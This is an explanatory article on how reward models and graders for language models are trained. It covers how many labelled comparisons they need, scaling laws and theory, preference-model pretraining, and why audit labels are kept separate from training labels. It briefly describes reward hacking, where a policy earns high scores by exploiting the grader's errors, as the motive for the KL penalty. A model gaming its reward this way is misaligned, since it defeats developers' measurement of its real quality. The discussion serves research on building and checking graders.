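# How much labelled data it takes to train a reward model and to audit a grader

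## What is a grader, and how is a reward model trained?

A grader is a machine-learning model that scores or judges the outputs of another model. Developers of large language models, the systems that produce text in products such as ChatGPT and Claude, use a grader's scores in training to steer the model towards some responses and away from others, and in evaluation to measure how good its responses are. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that these are largely the same task, but that researchers write about "reward models" for training and "evaluation metrics" for measurement, and those who work on one seldom cite work on the other.

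Graders judge outputs in place of people, and their standards mostly come from people. A human label is one person's recorded judgement of an output or a pair of outputs. Some labels are used to build a grader, and others to check whether its judgements are right. A method that reduces the number of labels needed to build a grader may not reduce the number needed to check it.

### Why training needs a grader

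In reinforcement learning, a model, called the policy, produces an output, receives a number (the reward) for it, and shifts towards outputs that get high rewards. For some tasks, an ordinary program can calculate the reward by running the policy's code against tests or comparing its final answer to a maths problem with the known one. Nobody can write such a program for "a helpful answer" or "a faithful summary". In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) attribute part of this difficulty to users having only an implicit understanding of the goal. They proposed learning the reward function from the user instead of writing it down.

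In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a separate network to do the scoring because their systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to score themselves. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and asked which was better. The network learned to predict the answers and then scored the agent's behaviour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the experiments with real labellers took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

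Language models inherited this division of labour. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning then ran for 256,000 episodes on the grader's scores alone. In each episode the policy receives a prompt x and writes a response y, and the grader returns a score r(x, y). Training maximises the average of

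R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model gave to it before reinforcement learning began, and β is a small constant. The second term, the KL penalty, lowers the reward as the policy drifts from its starting point. InstructGPT used β = 0.02, so a response whose log-probability had risen by 50 would lose one point of reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy exploring, and it keeps the outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on. On other kinds of text, the scores may mean little, and a policy can get high scores through the grader's errors (reward hacking).

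### Training a reward model, step by step

A reward model is a grader that learns from comparisons and gives each response a single number. A comparison is one prompt with two responses and a label showing which response is better.

**Sampling.** The developer collects prompts and has a model write several responses to each. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) reports a working assumption that the responses should come from the model family being trained, because each model has its own habits of phrasing. He adds that there is little documented evidence that this is necessary. The summarisation project used summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, the people who wrote the original posts, and various baselines.

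A labeller reads the prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. Labellers often mark their answer on a scale of five or eight points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce this to a plain A or B before training. The chosen response may still be wrong because, as Lambert stresses, it is only the better of the two.

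A count of comparisons can overstate how much independent data a reward model was trained on, so comparing label counts requires knowing whether each refers to prompts or to pairs. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, which are far from 36 independent judgements. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one pool, a single pass over the data overfitted the model, because each response could appear in as many as eight separate updates. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together fixed the overfitting.

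**Changing the output layer.** At every position in a text, a language model computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, which encodes what it has read so far. Its last layer, the unembedding layer, turns that list into one score for each token (word or word fragment) that might come next. To make a reward model, the developer replaces this layer with a scalar head, which is a linear layer with a single output. In the summarisation project, the head began with random weights, while the rest of the network kept its weights from earlier training. The score comes from the final token, because by then the network has read the whole prompt and response. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers appended a special end-of-context token to every sample and read the score there.

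**Fitting the scores.** A comparison says which response won and gives no number to imitate, so training needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first used to rank competitors from the results of their matches:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The letter σ stands for the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that A is preferred to B is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69. Elo chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale, where a gap of 0.8 equals about 139 points.

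Training then minimises the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37, if the labeller chose A, and −log 0.31, about 1.17, if the labeller chose B. The correction to the score difference is also larger when the label is less expected. Its strength is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. A mistaken label on an easy pair therefore causes a large correction in the wrong direction. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which stops the predicted probability from passing 95%.

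Developers usually go through the data only once. InstructGPT's reward model quickly overfitted with more passes.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same 0.69, so a score of 1.2 does not by itself mean "good". After training the reward model, InstructGPT's developers shifted all its scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, which sets a reference point but adds no information.

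*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of conditions that produces the Bradley–Terry assumption: every response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to that value, and the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. The paper also points out that reward modelling data are sparse. A public arena that ranks chatbots had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, whereas in reward modelling each response typically appears in only one comparison. That is too little data for any method to estimate a separate score for each response, so the network has to predict scores from features of the text. This is why the number of labels needed depends so much on the quality of the starting model.

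Sun and colleagues argue that the exact form of the model matters less than it seems, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. This holds when a developer uses the scores to pick the best of several responses, but less so under a KL penalty, where doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

### Three routes to a grader

**Direct fine-tuning** applies the procedure above directly to a general language model, adding a scalar head and training on human comparisons from the task at hand. InstructGPT and the summarisation project both used this method. The reward model can learn what people prefer only from those comparisons and from the language model's earlier training. The label counts, given later, vary widely.

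**Preference-model pretraining** adds a stage between ordinary language-model pretraining and fine-tuning on the target task. Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes training on millions of comparisons in this stage, then fine-tuning on thousands to tens of thousands from the target task. The millions of comparisons came from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. People had produced these signals while doing something else, so nobody had to be hired to label the data. *WorldPM* (2025) is a more recent model of this type, which its developers fine-tuned on human preference datasets of about 7,000 to 800,000 comparisons.

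**A judge** keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and gives its verdict in text. The developer writes instructions, adds the user's prompt and two responses, and asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. The instructions may include principles, or a rubric listing what a good answer to that prompt contains. A prompted judge needs no training comparisons. Developers also fine-tune judges. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the field moved from prompt-writing to training on examples and preference pairs, and more recently to reinforcement learning.

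Papers use overlapping names for graders. *RightDiff* (2026) sorts them into prompted judges, scalar reward models, and "generative reward models" that write out a judgement before giving a preference, while Lambert uses "generative reward modeling" for any use of a language model as a judge. Some graders fall between these types. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes generative models that learn to predict a label token and so produce a number without a written critique. Here, "judge" means any prompted or fine-tuned model that gives its verdict as text.

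### Training labels and audit labels

Training labels are the human labels used to build or tune a grader. Audit labels are trusted human labels kept out of that process and used only to check the result. The same example cannot serve both purposes, because training reduces the grader's error on the examples it uses, and can do so by memorising the quirks of individual labels. High agreement with the training labels is therefore little evidence of how well the grader will judge new outputs.

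Using held-out labels to choose a grader's settings or version is sound practice, but it makes them training labels, even though they never directly update the weights. Christiano and colleagues, for example, held out about 37% of the comparisons for each of their predictors and used them to set the strength of regularisation, which limits overfitting. *WorldPM* fine-tuned for at least two passes and kept the version with the lowest loss on a validation set.

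The same applies to the wording of a judge's prompt. Suppose a developer tries 20 wordings on 100 labelled examples, and each wording has a true accuracy of 70%. If their errors were independent, the best wording would on average appear about 78% accurate by luck. In an experiment on judging summaries, Gehrmann guarded against this by tuning the prompts on a validation set and reporting results on separate test examples.

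Using different examples for training and testing may not be enough if the examples are closely related. The InstructGPT paper split its data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. Pairs from one ranking should similarly be kept in the same set, since they share responses.

What labellers are asked to judge also matters. The InstructGPT team told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation of the policies. Even a carefully held-out set of training comparisons would therefore have measured agreement with the helpfulness-first priority rather than the one used in the final evaluation.

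Verdicts from another model are a poor substitute for audit labels when that model is related to the grader. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that a test is circular when the judge that supplied the training reward, or one from the same family, also does the final evaluation. It recommends a separate judge, a held-out human subset, or an outcome that a program can verify. If a developer later trains on the audit labels, the next audit needs new ones.

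### Accuracy, recall, precision and prevalence

The standard measure of a reward model is held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons outside the training data in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Guessing achieves 50%. InstructGPT's developers divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the new labellers and 72.4% on those who had supplied the training data. Both figures are better than they look, because the training labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

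Safety work often uses a grader for a different task, which is to flag the harmful outputs in a large set. A judge can answer yes or no for each output. A reward model gives a score, so someone has to set a cut-off below which an output is flagged. Because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, setting the cut-off requires labelled examples, which also count as training labels. The table gives invented counts for 10,000 outputs.

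| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 120 | 9,780 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are of the kind being looked for, here 100 harmful outputs in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful outputs that the grader flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 200, or 40%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 9,860 of 10,000, or 98.6%. A grader that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 99%, but a recall of zero.

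Precision also depends on prevalence. If 10% of the outputs were harmful, and the grader caught harmful outputs and wrongly flagged harmless ones at the same rates as before, it would raise about 909 flags, 800 of them correct, for a precision of 88%. Recall would still be 80%, because it depends only on the harmful outputs. Measuring recall therefore requires finding harmful outputs, and a reviewer drawing at random from the original set would read about a hundred outputs to find one.

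## How many comparisons does a reward model need if it starts from a general language model?

With direct fine-tuning, a reward model starts to beat guessing after between a few hundred and about 2,000 comparisons. It can keep improving into the hundreds of thousands, but each further gain takes many more labels than the last. The number needed also depends on how closely the training comparisons resemble the cases the reward model will later judge.

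### The 2,000-comparison threshold

Measuring this properly takes more human labels than most teams can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated its scores as the truth and called them the gold reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on varying amounts of the rest.

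With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance on the test pairs. Using their scores to pick responses also did little to raise the gold reward. Beyond 2,000, all the models improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

A small dataset also means fewer updates to the weights, so the models might have needed more training steps. To check, the team compared four passes over the same data with one pass over four times as much. The repeated passes did not change the gold reward, while the larger dataset raised it substantially, so the models had lacked data rather than training steps.

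The threshold of 2,000 comparisons is not fixed. Gao and colleagues found that larger models did not cross it much earlier than small ones, but they noted that this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and might be an artefact of their set-up. Results with human labels also suggest that a larger starting model can begin to improve with fewer comparisons. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-13B, an open language model with 13 billion parameters, on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy on 500 validation posts was 53.4% after 100 comparisons, 67.2% after 1,000 and 73.4% after 5,000, so half of Gao's threshold was enough for most of the improvement.

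The last of those figures is probably slightly too high, because the team used the same 500 posts to pick the best of ten training epochs. On a separate set of 200 posts, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 5,000 raised accuracy only from 68.5% to 69.5%. There was little room for improvement, because pairs of annotators agreed with each other only 70% of the time on a small sample of posts.

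Accuracy levels off for very small models too. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 125-million-parameter model averaged 60.4% accuracy when trained on a tenth of a human preference dataset, 64.8% with three tenths and 64.9% with half.

### The square-root-log law

Accuracy on held-out pairs is only a stand-in for what a developer wants, which is better responses from the policy. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula linking that improvement to the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. The best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

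√( min{ log M, K } )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence from the starting policy. KL divergence is the log-ratio in the KL penalty, averaged over the new policy's responses. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

The formula comes from a deliberately simple model of the problem. There is a large pool of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool suitable as answers. This overlap parameter stands for how well labels collected on some prompts carry over to others. Someone chooses M pairs in advance, without knowing the rewards, and obtains a label for each. The policy then sees the labels and the suitable responses, and picks one. However it uses the labels, its average gain over the starting policy satisfies

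gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof establishes two separate limits, and the smaller one applies.

The limit from K holds even with unlimited data. The starting policy chooses without any knowledge of the rewards, so the reward of its choice is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution. To earn more, the policy has to move probability towards high-reward responses, which are rare: a draw more than s standard deviations above the mean has a probability of roughly e^(−s²/2). Concentrating on such responses costs about s²/2 nats of divergence, so a budget of K buys about √(2K) standard deviations. The formal argument uses a standard inequality between divergence and averages to show that, for any positive number t,

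gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M holds however far the policy moves. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because the rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other response, and choosing one of the others earns only the average reward. Any gain must therefore come from the compared responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit a given prompt. Even with their exact rewards, a policy could do no better than pick the best one. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Replacing N with 2pM, plus one to cover prompts where no compared response is worth choosing, gives the second limit. Noisy labels cannot raise this limit, because the argument already assumes that the policy has the exact rewards of the compared responses.

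One construction comes within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound when the comparison and divergence budgets are both large. It compares every pair among about √(2M) responses once, then chooses the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt, within the divergence budget. It still works when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model instead of being error-free.

The table gives the upper bound with p set to 1 and K large enough not to matter. It also gives the labelling time, assuming 61.5 seconds per comparison, the average Scheurer and colleagues measured for their annotators.

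| Comparisons (M) | Upper bound on the gain | Labelling time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 | 3.77σ | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 4.17σ | 51 hours |
| 30,000 | 4.69σ | 513 hours |
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 5,125 hours |

Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the bound by about 24%, or 25% with the simpler formula √(log M). Adding 2,400 comparisons to a set of 600 raises the bound by 0.40σ, while adding 270,000 to a set of 30,000 raises it by 0.47σ.

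The law is also relevant to how hard to optimise, and Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of what the labels could provide, while a larger one risks letting the policy exploit the reward model's errors.

### Testing the law

To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold rewards. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot arena and split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs. They then fine-tuned language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these labelled pairs, with a single pass over the data.

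They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For a range of values of N, they selected the response that the trained reward model scored highest out of N and looked up that response's gold reward. They recorded the highest average gain across all values of N for each training set, then fitted curves to these peaks.

A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest model, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Using the scores instead to reweight the sampled responses, which imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, gave almost the same fits. When the team drew noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which flipped about a third of them, the curve explained 95% to 96% of the variation.

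This is strong evidence that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest model, plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation, which is statistically indistinguishable from 99.2%, and it fitted slightly better when that model's labels were noisy. The square root fitted better for the two larger models.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the height of the bound. Picking the best of N responses uses log N − (N − 1)/N nats, or about 8.0 for N = 8,192. The paper does not estimate p, but if p were 1, the upper bound would therefore have stopped rising at about 1,500 comparisons. The measured gains kept growing well past that, so they must have been some distance below the bound, and the fitted curves had a free intercept and slope to absorb the difference.

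The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two in the smallest set to a thousand in the largest, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. The results therefore cannot separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied prompts. No human supplied any of the labels, and the team found each peak by looking at the gold reward, which a developer with only human labels cannot do.

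Using each response only once was probably important. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models trained on human ratings of scientific hypotheses. If a rater prefers hypothesis A to B and B to C, this implies a preference for A over C. Adding such implied pairs to the training data caused severe overfitting, with accuracy near 90% on the training set and below 60% on the test set.

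### What sample-complexity theory adds

Sample-complexity theory asks how many examples a learner needs to bring its error below a given level. The standard analysis for reward models comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. In practice this corresponds to freezing the language model and training only the scalar head, with d equal to the length of the hidden state. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the fitted weights after n comparisons is at most

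C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and reaching the same error with twice as many features takes about twice as many. The formula cannot give a label count, because C is unspecified and grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

The pessimistic part of this result is that the number of labels needed grows with d, the number of features. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, has 2,048 features at its last layer, and larger models have more. Taken literally, the formula implies that larger models need more labels, which is not what Gao and colleagues saw. Full fine-tuning changes the features, so the formula does not strictly apply to it. Also, only some of the features are likely to have much to do with what people prefer.

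*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) shows that if only k of the d features affect the reward, the best achievable squared error falls from the order of d/n to the order of (k/n) · log(d/k), even when nobody knows in advance which features matter. A practical way to get close to this rate is to add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which drives most of them to zero.

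When only the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B was trained on 800 comparisons, the penalty left about 4.5% of the weights in use, or 92 of 2,048. If those were the features that mattered, k · log(d/k) would be about 285, and the number of comparisons required would fall to roughly a seventh. The measured benefit was more modest: the penalty improved accuracy by at least 3% with the rest of the network frozen, and by 0.9% with full fine-tuning. The share of weights in use rose to 7.5% with 3,200 comparisons, so the number of relevant features is less fixed than the theory assumes.

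A small average error does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues' bound measures error only on the kinds of differences that the training comparisons contain. Suppose one response appears in a single comparison and happens to win. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which is what the standard loss produces, will give it the highest score the model allows. A policy that always chooses the top-scoring response will then choose this one, however many comparisons the others have received. Zhu and colleagues proved that, in an example with four possible actions, the policy's expected shortfall stays at 0.1 or more for every sample size above 1, so collecting more comparisons does not always fix the problem.

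To fix this, Zhu and colleagues score each response at the low end of its plausible range, so a response with little data gets a low score. In the four-action example, the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The general guarantee requires coverage, which means the comparisons must provide enough information about the responses a good policy would give. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a rough substitute for this cautious scoring, since it keeps the policy near responses like those in the data.

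A later result suggests that the KL penalty may be enough without deliberate pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with the penalty, the plain estimate comes within ε of the best penalised reward after on the order of 1/ε comparisons. Earlier results for general preferences required 1/ε². Halving ε therefore doubles the number of labels instead of quadrupling it.

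This is consistent with the four-action example because the two results concern different goals. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on one response, so a single bad estimate can ruin it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of strength β, the best policy can raise the probability of any response by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which limits the harm from one bad estimate. This protection weakens as β shrinks. At InstructGPT's value of 0.02, the factor would be e^50, about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to be a practical limit. Wu and colleagues' guarantee for policies that collect new labels as they learn contains the same exponential factor.

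The error rate of 1/√n and the gain of √(log M) rest on opposite assumptions about generalisation. In the linear model, every comparison improves the estimates of the same d weights and so makes the score of every response more accurate, whereas in the model behind the square-root-log law, a comparison gives information only about the responses being compared. A real reward model lies somewhere between the two, and a developer can't use either theory to decide whether to buy 5,000 labels or 50,000.

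### Five thousand matching labels against ninety thousand others

All these counts assume that the training comparisons resemble the ones the reward model will later judge. Scheurer and colleagues were able to test what happens when the two sets differ. Their task was the same as in OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, and their posts came from the same Reddit collection, but different models wrote the summaries and different people labelled them. The team trained OPT-13B once on 5,000 of their own comparisons and once on 90,000 of OpenAI's. The table gives each version's accuracy, with standard errors.

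| Training data | New validation set (500 posts) | New development set (200 posts) | OpenAI's test set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 new comparisons | 73.4% ± 1.9 | 69.5% ± 3.2 | 61.9% ± 0.2 |
| 90,000 OpenAI comparisons | 68.6% ± 2.0 | 69.0% ± 3.2 | 69.3% ± 0.2 |

The clearest result is on OpenAI's test set, where the model trained on OpenAI's data was ahead by 7.4 points. On the new validation set, the model trained on the smaller dataset was ahead by 4.8 points, but that gap is less certain because of the standard errors and because the team used the validation posts to choose the epoch. The two models were level on the development set, but those posts came from OpenAI's training split, so the model trained on OpenAI's 90,000 comparisons may already have seen other summaries of them. Even if the 4.8-point gap is discounted, 18 times as many labels from a related project brought no measurable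 advantage on the new comparisons.

The loss function helps to explain this. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each pair occurs in the data. Kinds of pairs that are rare in training therefore have almost no influence on the result. If people's preferences do not fit any single set of scores, for instance because they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the mix of training pairs determines which preferences the model gets wrong. Collecting more pairs in the same mix does not correct those errors.

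Pukdee and colleagues also identify two properties of a dataset that determine how many comparisons training needs. One is the margin, the gap in score between the two responses in a pair. The other is connectivity, the extent to which the comparisons link different responses together. Choosing pairs differently can greatly reduce the number needed. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), 2,048 comparisons whose winner was the best of 16 sampled responses gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary pairs. This took a quarter as many comparisons but required generating twice as many responses. Another reward model supplied the preferences in that experiment, so ranking the 16 responses took no human work. A person asked to find the best of 16 would have to read them all, so the labelling work would fall by less than the number of comparisons.

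## How much labelling does pretraining on preference data save?

Preference-model pretraining helps a reward model most when there are only hundreds or a few thousand comparisons for fine-tuning. The gain in accuracy usually shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. No study has measured how many labels pretraining saves at equal accuracy. Two newer methods pretrain without any votes or labels, but their developers did not test them with different numbers of fine-tuning labels.

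### Learning from votes and reverted edits

The idea goes back to Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which used 5.8 million pairs from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 1.4 million from Wikipedia and 1.1 million from Reddit. For Stack Exchange, the paper treated the answer with the higher score as the better one. An answer's score was based on the logarithm of its upvotes, with one point added if the asker had accepted it.

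The team trained seven language models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, for one pass through this mixture. They then fine-tuned each model on seven smaller datasets and compared it with a version that had skipped this stage. One dataset contains human comparisons of summaries from OpenAI's summarisation project. Another, HellaSwag, tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a described event, and the other five contain questions about ethics. Only the summary comparisons closely resemble the data that developers collect to train a reward model.

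With 500 fine-tuning pairs, pretraining on preference data clearly raised average accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed four times as many comparisons, 2,000, before they did much better than chance. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the benefit was clearest below about 10,000 pairs.

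Pretraining on preference data can also make a model worse. A model pretrained with only the usual preference loss did better than one without this pretraining when there were few fine-tuning pairs, but worse when there were more. Pretraining helped consistently when the researchers added a second loss, which trained the model to predict the better text of each pair word by word. The second loss alone made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that with the preference loss alone, the model learns shortcuts, such as judging by length or by how often certain words occur.

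### Why good and bad labels worked better than rankings

The version that worked best did not train on rankings of two texts. The team converted each pair in which text A beat text B into two new pairs:

- A with the label "good" beats A with the label "bad".
- B with the label "bad" beats B with the label "good".

After this conversion, called binarisation, each comparison is between two labels for the same text. The model learns whether a text is good or bad, without having to place all texts on a single scale. Binarised pretraining gave about 5 points more accuracy than ranked pretraining at 500 fine-tuning pairs, and about 2 points more at 5,000. These figures are averages over tests that varied a good deal, and they don't measure the gain over no preference pretraining.

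The researchers' explanation is that a ranking learned from forum votes may conflict with the ranking the developer wants, and fine-tuning then has to undo it. They tested this with 676 made-up symbols in a random order. They pretrained separate models on versions of that order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, and one more model only on whether a symbol belonged to the first or second half. They then fine-tuned the models to say which of two symbols came earlier in the original order.

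The more swaps there were, the more fine-tuning examples the model needed, and beyond some point pretraining was worse than no pretraining. The model that had learned only the two halves did about as well as the one with 40 swaps. It is therefore best to pretrain on a closely matching ranking, but developers seldom have one. When the match is poor, good/bad labels do less damage than a full ranking.

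The team also tried replacing the worse human comment in each Reddit pair with text from a language model. This improved results considerably on HellaSwag and somewhat on summaries, but the ethics results were mixed. A model wrote all the wrong answers in HellaSwag and many of the summaries, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to recognise machine-written text.

### WorldPM and its 15 million pairs

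Four years later, Alibaba's Qwen team took the method much further in *WorldPM*. They first trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The Stack Exchange model scored 84.4% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, against 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora, and led on the other four benchmarks. A version trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board scored 83.3% and predicted chatbot users' votes just as well as the version trained on all topics. Much of what the model learned from the votes therefore seems to depend little on the question's subject.

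The team then collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them, using each pair once. The paper calls its approach binary, like Anthropic's, but it sets out the ordinary procedure of scoring two answers and applying the Bradley–Terry loss.

Before any fine-tuning, the researchers tested how the models improved as the number of pretraining pairs grew:

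- On adversarial tests, where the worse response is well written but wrong or off-topic, all three sizes improved steadily.
- On objective tests, such as maths and code, the 72-billion model improved throughout. The 7-billion model improved slightly on some tests and got worse on harder ones, and the smallest did not improve on any.
- On subjective tests, more pretraining did not help at any size. Test losses soon levelled off, and some rose. The labels for these tests came from visitors to the public site Chatbot Arena, from trained annotators and from GPT-4.

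The team suspected that style was part of the reason. Early in pretraining, the model was right on 82% of the pairs where forum users preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. It then slowly improved on the second group and relied less on length. That change would lower its score on a test whose labellers favour long answers. When the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did beat the 7-billion one on two of the three sets of labels. Further pretraining still brought no improvement, and the researchers did not explain why.

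Forum votes helped least on the judgements for which human labels are hardest to replace. Programs can often check maths and code, and the paper notes that developers now rely on reward models mainly where no such check exists.

### Fine-tuning with and without the extra stage

The Qwen team next fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets, starting from either the pretrained reward model or the plain language model. The datasets were HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 comparisons), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and a collection from the RLHFlow project (about 800,000). The team describes all three as human preference data, but GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's ratings.

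*WorldPM* reports its gains as relative percentages, which look larger than the same gains in percentage points of accuracy. For example, the 72-billion-parameter model's score on a code test rose from 60.75 to 69.30 with the smallest dataset, a gain of 8.55 points that the paper reports as 14.08%. The table shows the change in points for selected tests, after the paper's adjustment for style.

| Test | 72B, 7,000 | 72B, 100,000 | 72B, 800,000 | 7B, 7,000 | 7B, 100,000 | 7B, 800,000 |
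|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot Arena users' votes | +1.9 | +1.8 | +0.8 | +1.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Maths (PPE) | +7.2 | +5.4 | +3.7 | +0.6 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | +8.6 | +2.9 | +1.3 | +3.3 | +3.7 | +2.4 |
| Well-written but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | +6.6 | +0.8 | −0.4 | +7.7 | +1.3 | +2.3 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | +0.9 | −1.1 | −0.5 | +1.3 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| Safety (RewardBench) | +1.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +3.9 | −2.3 | +1.2 |
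| Safe requests that look harmful (RM-Bench) | +1.6 | 0.0 | −1.3 | +3.5 | +0.3 | +3.2 |
| Harmful requests (RM-Bench) | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Average of all 18 tests | +3.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 | +2.6 | +1.2 | +1.3 |

At 72 billion parameters, the average gain almost disappears with the largest dataset. At 7 billion, it halves between the smallest and the middle dataset and then stays about the same. The three datasets differ in their prompts, responses and labellers as well as in their number of comparisons. The team did not fine-tune on subsets of one dataset, which would have separated the effects of these differences.

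The safety results are mixed. With 7,000 comparisons, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on three of the four safety tests. With the larger datasets, its scores changed by between −1.3 and +0.4 points. The researchers think this may be related to how the pretrained model handles requests that only look harmful. Three of the tests also left little room for improvement, because most scores were already above 90%.

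Scores on the harmlessness test did have room to improve, but they depended far more on the choice of fine-tuning data than on pretraining on preference data. The 72-billion-parameter model with this pretraining scored 70.3% after fine-tuning on the 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the 800,000 from RLHFlow. Without it, the scores were 69.4% and 60.5%.

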